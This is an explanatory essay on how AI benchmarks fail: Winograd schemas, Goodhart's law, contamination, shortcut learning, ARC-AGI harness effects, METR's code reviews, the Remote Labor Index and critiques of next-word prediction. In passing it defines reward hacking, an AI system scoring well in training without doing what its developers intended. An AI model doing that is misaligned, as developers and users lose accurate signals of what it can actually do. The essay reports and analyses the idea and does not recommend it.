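Vid Kocijan and his colleagues further trained the language model BERT on sentences adapted from Wikipedia and on a set of easier pronoun problems. They did not program in any facts about the sizes of trophies, so anything the model had learned about fitting objects into containers came from text.

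The 90.1% score on the original Winograd schemas came from a project meant to make the test harder. Sakaguchi and colleagues thought that programs were approaching human scores without common sense, so they built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems written by paid online workers. They then automatically discarded problems that simple statistical classifiers usually got right. But when they trained a language model on WinoGrande, it did much better on the original schemas.

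By 2021 a language model scored about 91% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of its problems broke Levesque's rules. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square", but the sentence had already described the tablecloths as square. The filter had also removed one sentence from many pairs, so more than half of the remaining problems had no partner. Pairing had held shallow rules to 50%, and they could score higher on problems without a partner.

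### Warnings the designers accepted

Several people had expected this. Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis on 5 February 2011, before any program had made much progress. He predicted that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He liked Winograd's example but considered it one type among thousands.

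Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that April that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing the test would be enough to convince them that a program was intelligent. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that researchers would learn to game any test that narrow.

A 2022 paper by Kocijan, the graduate student who fulfilled Hovy's prediction, says that these critics "turned out to be correct". His co-authors included Davis and Leora Morgenstern, another of the test's designers. People rarely publish a detailed account of why their own test failed, though Drew McDermott had asked for such accounts in 1976.

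The critics were right that passing would not prove understanding, but Hofstadter was less accurate about how programs would pass. He expected tricks designed for one narrow kind of sentence. Some programs did receive special training, but in 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the standard set without it. GPT-3 was a general-purpose language model, built to predict text, that could also translate and answer questions.

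All these scores may be inflated. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lenient marking, flawed sentences and leakage from the training text had raised them, and scores fell sharply when they corrected for these problems. The schemas had been on the web for years, so a model's training text could include them. However, Kocijan and colleagues note that this critique examined models specially trained on the task, so it applies less to GPT-3.

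### Four lessons

Kocijan and colleagues drew four lessons for people who design tests:

- **Be careful with proxy problems.** Designers rarely give a solid argument that solving the proxy requires the target ability. The Winograd challenge assumed that a program that passed would have common sense, and also that it could act intelligently in general. Both assumptions were false.
- **Don't assume that a task requires the method people use.** People seem to resolve the pronouns by using everyday knowledge, but that does not mean a machine has to.
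- **Cover the whole of the target ability.** Only one schema involved reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs. None dealt with ethical choices, and hardly any touched on crafts such as knitting.
- **Expect a conflict between easy marking and convincing results.** Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers. The designers left this out because they saw no clear way to grade an explanation. Later tests found that models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right reason for it.

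The assumption that solving the schemas required common sense seems to have done the most damage. Covering more subjects might not have helped much, since Kocijan and colleagues themselves think that language models would probably have solved those schemas too. The designers had noticed that they used common sense to answer the questions, and inferred that anything else would need it too. People had made the same inference about chess, but it was more tempting here because nearly everyone can resolve pronouns and no one knew another way to do it in 2010.

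Asking for explanations would have made Winograd schemas a stronger test in 2019, but probably not for long. Language models can now explain why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase and say what would happen with a bigger suitcase or a folding trophy. An explanation is also text, and a model could in principle learn to produce it without the understanding it is supposed to show. It is still better evidence than a choice between two nouns, because a model is much less likely to produce a good explanation by guessing.

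### Common sense after the test

In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues concluded that common-sense reasoning was still one of AI's major unsolved problems. They wrote that language models often gave nonsensical answers, and that successful applications almost always avoided the issue. They doubted that any set of short, uniform questions could test common sense, and suggested two larger tasks: reading a long document and answering open questions about it in free form, and carrying out a new task from verbal instructions.

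In 2025 and 2026 people were using language models for both every day. This undermines the claim that useful systems avoid the problem, though it does not show that the models have everything people mean by common sense. Someone who asks for help with packing a van, or with an awkward message to a neighbour, leaves most of the relevant facts unsaid, and a system that could not fill them in would be of little use.

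The recent Turing tests also provide some evidence about common sense, because Kocijan and colleagues had suggested questioning systems interactively as an alternative. They expected AI to make more mistakes about concrete matters, such as a pot knocked off a counter, than about abstract ones. In the Finnish games, judges based 14 of their 178 round-by-round verdicts on signs of access to the physical world, and those verdicts were right no more often than wrong. Jones and Bergen found that questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Neither result is strong evidence that the models have common sense. The judges were amateurs, few of them probed physical reasoning in any depth, and a model can describe wind on its face by drawing on what many people have written about it. But if language models still made the blatant mistakes about everyday things that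 Kocijan and colleagues described, an hour's conversation should have given some judges an easy way to identify them.

So their conclusion about the test still stands, while their description of the state of AI is out of date. A score of 90% in 2019 did not show that a program had common sense, and what later models can do does not change that. They also wrote that a language model's success with the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards solving the larger problem reliably. That was true, but the same kind of method, with larger models and more training, went on to do far more than resolve pronouns. (Why learning to predict text should have improved so many abilities at once is a separate question.)

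The Winograd challenge may have been a fairly good guide to which methods would prove productive. Most methods could solve toy problems, but nearly every approach except language models failed on the Winograd sentences for most of a decade. One case can't establish that such tests are good at picking methods, and the pattern is easy to see in hindsight. But a researcher who concluded in 2019 that the test was broken, and so ignored the programs that had beaten it, would have missed the most productive line of work in the field.

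## Benchmarks as goals: when raising the score replaces the aim

The Winograd schemas were flawed from the start because a program could solve them without common sense. A good benchmark can also become a worse test because developers begin to work on raising the score itself.

Researchers have good reasons to pursue high benchmark scores. A developer who has trained two versions of a model can use a benchmark to choose between them within hours. High scores also help to promote the work. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell writes that a big improvement on a benchmark can get a paper into a leading conference. Companies nearly always announce a new system with its scores, usually on benchmarks where it beats the competition.

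*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart. Scores rise partly because systems become more able, but a developer who keeps whichever version scores higher also selects for anything else that raises scores.

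### Ability plus error

The pursuit of chess ratings is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

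A small model shows how aiming at a measure can spoil it. Suppose that

score = ability + error

where the error is luck plus anything else that changes the score without changing the ability. Suppose also that ability and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so an average system scores 0. How much ability should one expect in a system that scores s?

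The answer is s multiplied by some fraction k. The right k is the one that leaves the remainder, ability − k × score, uncorrelated with the score:

1. The covariance of ability with the score is var(ability), because the error is independent of ability.
2. The covariance of k × score with the score is k × (var(ability) + var(error)).
3. These cancel when k = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(error)).

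Under these assumptions, a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so it averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore

expected ability = s × var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(error)).

If a system scores 4 and the variances of ability and error are both 1, its expected ability is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Suppose developers then tune their systems to the test, some much more than others, which raises the error variance to 9. The expected ability falls to 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, so the same score now indicates a fifth as much ability. About one system in 430 would have scored 4 or more before the tuning, and about one in ten would afterwards.

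When every developer tunes equally, by contrast, all the scores rise together. If tuning added 3 points to every score and left the error variance at 1, a score of 4 would indicate an ability of (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5.

In this model the top scorer is still the best choice, however large the error variance is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this depends on how the errors are distributed. Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. If they are more common than very large differences in ability, most of the highest scores come from errors, and among the top scorers a higher score can even go with lower ability. They estimate that with such errors, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. A leaked test could plausibly produce such errors, because a system that has memorised the answers can get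 full marks with very little ability.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart:

- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects high scores also selects favourable errors, as in the calculation above. No inexact measure is free of this.
- **Extremal.** The measure follows the goal in the ordinary range but not far outside it. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Mitchell's worry about giving bar exams to language models is similar. The exam's designers could assume that no candidate had memorised large parts of the internet.
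- **Causal.** Someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. If a teacher trains pupils in exam technique, their marks go up on two different tests, but a mark on one then reveals less about how they will do on the other.
- **Adversarial.** Other people exploit the measure for purposes of their own. In a well-known and possibly untrue story, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

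All four kinds can affect a single benchmark at once. The causal kind probably matters most for language models, because developers use scores to decide what to train on as well as which model to keep.

### Leaked questions and shortcuts

In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal describes what may be the most important rule in machine learning: "you must never train on the data you test with". Developers of language models find this rule hard to follow because they train on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are also published, sometimes with the answers. When test questions get into the training data, researchers call it *contamination*.

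Even partial contamination can raise a benchmark score substantially. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions unaided, but half of the questions were in its training data and it reproduces their answers. It will get all of the leaked half and 60% of the rest right, for an overall score of 80%.

One way to detect this is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its data ended, and much worse on later ones. The later problems might have been harder, but it would be an odd coincidence if they became harder at just that point.

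Secret questions prevent contamination but not *shortcut learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer but has little to do with the ability researchers want to test. Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, but was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) cites image classifiers that are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than on a beach.

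New photographs from the same clinics would presumably have contained rulers in the same pattern. The network would then have scored just as high on a test with no leaked pictures, and the problem would have appeared only at a clinic that used rulers differently.

Researchers can find shortcuts by changing something that should not matter. A team at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Every model the team tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks. Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the careful control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reached an answer.

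Such blunders have become harder to find. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, still regularly failed one school-level problem, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. But models had come close to the average person's score on a benchmark of similar traps. Epoch AI thought the remaining traps probably mattered little in practice, because a model would often catch its own mistake during a longer task.

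### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought that a high score could be misleading even if no questions had leaked and the system used no shortcuts. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task does not measure intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

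This gives a general explanation of what went wrong with chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that they could have used to learn something else. Deep Blue did not acquire its skill that way, and Chollet would say that the intelligence on display was mostly that of the engineers. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

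He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His formula is technical, but for tasks that a system learns to some required level, the idea is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)].

Generalising is difficult when a system has to handle situations very unlike the ones it practised on. A system gets less credit if it began with a lot of relevant knowledge or needed a lot of practice. For example, suppose two systems with the same small amount of built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. The faster learner gets up to 100 times as much credit for that game.

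Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as something to calculate. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition of intelligence, including learning efficiency, and prefers one based on prediction.

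A more practical objection is that skill gained from large amounts of training data is still useful. Someone who wants a contract translated need not care how much text the translation program learned from. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people want only the specified task done, but he thinks it is the wrong measure for a system meant to cope with situations its developers did not plan for, as the word "general" in AGI implies.

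### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper included a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet intended the puzzles to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object. Because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, practising on earlier puzzles was supposed to help only a little.

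ARC-AGI-2 is a harder collection of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need, so it partly reflects how efficiently the player learns. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and argues that real-world tasks make the same demands.

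Models reached high scores on each version sooner than its designers might have hoped. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, according to AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. Less than a year later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4% for that model. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported in March 2026 that people solved the games reliably while every leading model scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 had scored 100%.

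The leaderboard, ARC Prize's *Results*, also shows how badly one version of the test predicted scores on the next:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview (October) | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 100% |

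Inkling 2 Small solves four-fifths of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but made almost no progress in unfamiliar games. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn new things, the model should have made some. Its developers may have trained it on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, or the games may require exploration and memory that the puzzles do not. In either case, ARC-AGI-2 was measuring something narrower than its name implies.

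Scores also depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. The Decoder, a news site, put its score at 7.8%. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories instead of losing them. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

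The next model showed the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. With an adapter that preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, at lower cost and on a lower reasoning setting. A benchmark score can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. The low scores in July were partly due to the harness, so they did not prove that these models could not learn a new game.

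It is harder to say how much of the rise came from training for the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and The Decoder reports that it translated the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before. That looks more like reasoning than recall. The ARC Prize contest, in which teams have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, provides similar evidence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It was not trained on the test games, but learned each one by trying short sequences of moves and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

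But Frieder's team also used reinforcement learning on recorded runs of the system for some of its entries, and attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training. Such experience belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, but the leaderboard omits it. ARC Prize publishes the dollar cost of a run, but not how many similar puzzles a model was trained on. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles without seeing any of the hidden test puzzles, and outsiders can't tell how many it generated.

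### Training tasks modelled on evaluations

By late 2025 the best models did very well on difficult evaluations but affected the economy less than their scores seemed to imply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this puzzle in *Ilya Sutskever*, his November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever gave the example of a model that is asked to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, it apologises and brings back the first.

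One of Sutskever's explanations concerned how developers choose training data. When they first train a language model to predict text, they use all the text they can get, so there is little to choose. For reinforcement learning, somebody has to design the tasks, and Sutskever had heard that every company had teams doing this. Those teams want the model to have impressive scores when it is released, so they take inspiration from the evaluations, probably without meaning to. If models are also poor at generalising, the training improves the scores much more than it improves anything else.

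Training inspired by a benchmark's questions would not count as contamination, since it includes no test questions. A hidden test set would not reveal it either, because the hidden questions are of the same kind as the ones that inspired the training. If a score is modeled as ability plus error, this sort of tuning raises the error variance.

Patel replied that he liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers" who focus too much on evaluations. (Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.) The remark was Patel's, though people often credit it to Sutskever.

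Sutskever then compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought that current models resembled the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate variations. In Chollet's terms, both students have the skill, but the second acquired it far more efficiently.

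The analogy is persuasive about what is missing, but offers little insight into how to supply it. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that some people just have "it". He gave no measurements and relied partly on what he had heard about other companies. His company is betting that the field needs new research ideas more than further scaling, so he had some interest in the diagnosis. Still, the incentive he described is obvious, and it would be surprising if nobody had responded to it.

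Patel took the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a supply chain of companies that build training tasks to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this work pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not close. But models that have learned to program from purpose-built tasks might help researchers find a better way for models to learn. The work would then have contributed to AGI, even though AGI would not learn that way.

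A few months before Sutskever's interview, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a nearly opposite explanation for the rising scores. *The Second Half* (Yao, 2025) argues that a single recipe now generalises across most tasks. The recipe is to train a model on huge amounts of text, then apply reinforcement learning in which the model can reason before it acts. Yao wrote that a researcher's new method might improve results on a task by 5%, and the next general model would then improve them by 30% without being designed for that task. If so, much of the rise in scores reflects real ability, because nobody was tuning for the benchmark.

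Yao and Sutskever could each be right about different benchmarks, because a company is more likely to model its training on the dozen evaluations that appear in every announcement than on an obscure one. Neither offered a way to tell how much of the improvement came from such training.

They did agree that high scores had not produced comparable usefulness. Yao called this the "utility problem" and blamed it on the way researchers set up evaluations:

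- A model usually receives a task, works alone and gets a mark. A customer service agent in a real company has to keep talking to the customer.
- Researchers run the tasks of a benchmark separately and average the results. An engineer who works on the same code for a year gets better at it, but a benchmark that starts afresh with each task gives no credit for that.

He wanted researchers to spend more effort on new kinds of evaluation and less on harder versions of the old ones. He noted that people whose exam-based benchmark is too easy will most likely write a harder exam.

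Yao's history of the field also offers some defence of benchmarks. Researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on a set of translation tasks from 2014. Yao counted more than 160,000 citations for the Transformer paper and about 1,300 for the report that introduced the tasks. The benchmark helped researchers recognise a method that turned out to work almost everywhere, even though a better translation score could not prove general intelligence. This is the most successful case of a benchmark serving as a route towards general intelligence.

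### Whether scores measure what their names say

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as tests of abstract abilities such as reasoning but lacked clear definitions of those abilities. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

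Leaving out the statistics can make a small lead look like progress. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on different samples of 100 questions. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between equally good models, so the 4-point lead is little evidence that the second model is better. Nguyen describes a related problem, the *benchmark lottery*, in which a small change in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank.

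Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers design benchmarks, so their results can't show how inaccurate any particular score is. To find that out, someone has to measure the same work in a second way. Epoch AI recommends judging AI work the way people already judge one another's, as the organisers of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad did when official judges marked AI solutions by the usual criteria. This approach lacks the easy marking that has made benchmarks popular since before the Winograd schemas.

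Benchmarks normally mark code by running automated tests on it, but the people who maintain a real program also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. When METR's researchers inspected the passing code by hand, they found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes.

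METR's larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used a popular benchmark of real bug reports. Project maintainers reviewed code by AI systems from 2024 and 2025 that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR corrected for how often maintainers reject good human code.

These results are evidence of a large error in the scores, but they don't show that the scores were worthless, since about half of the passing code in the later study was good enough to use. The systems also had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would, so METR did not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the systems could do. Telling a model what the maintainers expect might close some of the gap.

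### Paid work as a test

The *Remote Labor Index* is closer than a set of exam questions to what most people want from AI. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. These took the professionals almost 29 hours on average. People compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

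The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models were already winning gold medals in mathematics, so Sutskever and Yao had good reason to be puzzled. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

A separate measure based on whole pieces of paid work rose about sixteenfold. It should have barely moved if most of the year's progress on benchmarks had come from developers merely getting better at passing tests. Some of the ability behind the benchmark scores was evidently real, or the same methods improved both measures.

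The index also shows that a near-perfect score on another benchmark may imply little about performance on freelance work. GPT-6 Astra, which could score 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, succeeded on only about 21% of the freelance projects, according to Anthropic's table. Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower on the games but did about twice as well on the projects. Some of the failures may have been due to weak vision or unsuitable software rather than difficulty in learning. But a client would still have rejected the work, and ARC Prize had argued that its games made the same demands as real tasks.

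Companies have begun to include the Remote Labor Index in their announcements, so it now faces the same pressure as other benchmarks. Human judges are harder to satisfy than automated tests, but a developer could commission thousands of similar freelance projects and train on them. This training would make the models more useful to clients, because the skill is most of what clients want, but it would make the index weaker evidence that a model could learn a trade it had not been trained for. The index also leaves out jobs that require discussion with the client, which was one of Yao's complaints about evaluations in general.

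## Next-word prediction: the problem many experts called wrong

The language models that now do freelance projects and learn unfamiliar games all began by learning to predict the next word of a text. Next-word prediction has led further than anything else the field has tried, although many leading researchers called it the wrong problem and several still do. It seems an odd problem to choose, because few people need a machine that completes sentences, and the skill seems even further from general intelligence than chess. It is therefore a good case for examining what it means to say that researchers are solving the wrong problem.

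### What the training rewards

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every *token*, which may be part of a word) a probability of coming next in a text. *Pretraining*, the first stage of its training, adjusts the network to raise the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This is repeated for trillions of words.

The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average penalty. With invented probabilities, it works out like this:

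| Next word | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is 2.77. Suppose an earlier sentence mentioned a trip to a Belgian sweet shop, and a better model uses that sentence to raise the probability of "chocolate" to 0.50. The penalty for that word drops to 0.69 and the loss to 1.69. To get that improvement, the model needs something that works like knowledge of what Belgian sweet shops sell.

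*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that the loss also measures compression. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is the number of bits needed to store the word for someone who has the same model. "Chocolate" takes 5.6 bits at a probability of 0.02 and one bit at 0.50. A model with more knowledge of the world can therefore store the same text in fewer bits.

Reasoning can lower the loss too. Suppose a text contains 4,316 × 2,789 = 12,037,324. A model that guesses each of the eight digits at random has a loss of about 2.3 per digit, or 18.4 in all, while a model that can multiply has almost none. Memorising products would not help much, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and most never appear in the training text.

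But there are cheaper ways to improve. Rounding both numbers gives the first digit, and 6 × 9 = 54 gives the last, which removes a quarter of the penalty without any real multiplication. Such sums are also rare. If their digits make up one token in a million, perfect multiplication would lower the average loss by only about two millionths, so training gives the model very little push to learn it. The argument that prediction requires reasoning is therefore strong for a nearly perfect predictor and much weaker for any model that people have actually trained. (Even a perfect predictor would be a strange sort of genius, since it would have to reproduce the mistakes people make in their sums.)

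There is some direct evidence that prediction can produce more than word association. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Othello is small and orderly, so the result does not prove that a model of ordinary text represents everything the text is about.

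In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability these models assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. This seems a small rise for such a large difference in ability, though the later models also had much more training of other kinds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Researchers could forecast the loss, but they had no theory for predicting what a model with that loss could do.

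### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason to expect simple training on a huge scale to work best. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have proved "ultimately the most effective". He explains that computing power hardly changes during a research project, so the obvious way to improve results is to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But over a slightly longer period, computers become vastly more powerful, and methods that can use the extra power, by searching or learning, overtake those with built-in knowledge.

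He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Cyc would fit as well.

Sutton's lesson is a route claim, but it predicts only which method will win at a given problem, not whether solving that problem will lead to anything else. Deep Blue is one of his success stories, and its search method beat programs with more chess knowledge, yet it led to very little outside chess. A researcher can therefore follow the lesson faithfully and still work on the wrong problem. Japan's Fifth Generation project is a different warning, since it had plenty of computation but no way for its machines to learn the rules they lacked.

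It is also debatable whether language models follow the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, which is full of human knowledge. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using various combinations of the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. Some of the better data came from wider collection, but some came from filters that people designed. People may now be using their judgement to choose training data instead of to write rules. The largest commercial training runs use millions of times more computation than these experiments, so the proportions could be different there.

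### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has given several arguments against language models, including a mathematical one in 2023. If each word has some probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

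The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the model can't recover from its errors. A person who makes one mistake per page can still produce a correct book by rereading and correcting it. It was an open question in 2023 whether a language model could do the same.

LeCun's more recent arguments concern the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI, and considers language models a dead end. In a Seoul talk that October, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted that predicting words works very well for programming and mathematics. But he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He wants systems that learn physical and causal rules and can predict the results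 of their own actions.

LeCun also compared the amount of data in text with what a child sees. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reports his calculation. A language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerves, or 115 terabytes in all. LeCun concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

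The comparison shows that text is a small part of what people experience, but it doesn't show that the rest is necessary for intelligence. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. Children born blind miss almost all of those 115 terabytes and still develop ordinary human intelligence, though they learn a lot by touch and movement. LeCun's alternative is also a form of prediction, so he and the language-model companies disagree mainly about what a machine should learn to predict.

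Other critics put less emphasis on the senses. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) think that a general intelligence could manage with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. In their view, language models lack the ability to keep learning in real time, form new concepts and monitor their own reasoning. A language model gets nearly all its knowledge before anyone uses it, and neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones. Voss and Jovanović call it "extremely unlikely" that minor enhancements would turn such models into AGI.

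Peter Voss, one of three people who coined the term AGI in 2002, has his own company in the field. He and Jovanović argue that most researchers fall into a "Narrow AI trap". Under pressure to show quick results, people solve a task with their own intelligence instead of building a system that could solve it. They suggest asking whether a piece of work is an identified step in a detailed plan for AGI, and say that generative AI research is not. They also warn that an early AGI would do badly on existing benchmarks. This may be true, but it makes their own approach hard to test, as Cyc was.

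Sutton himself criticized language models. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they learn to imitate what people say, and that predicting the next word isn't a goal in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't change anything in the world. He contrasted them with animals, which try something, see what happens and learn from it. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, which would be another example of his lesson. He also thought that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to human intelligence. Brooks had said much the same about insects and elephants, but his own attempt to build up from simple creatures stalled well before it reached language.

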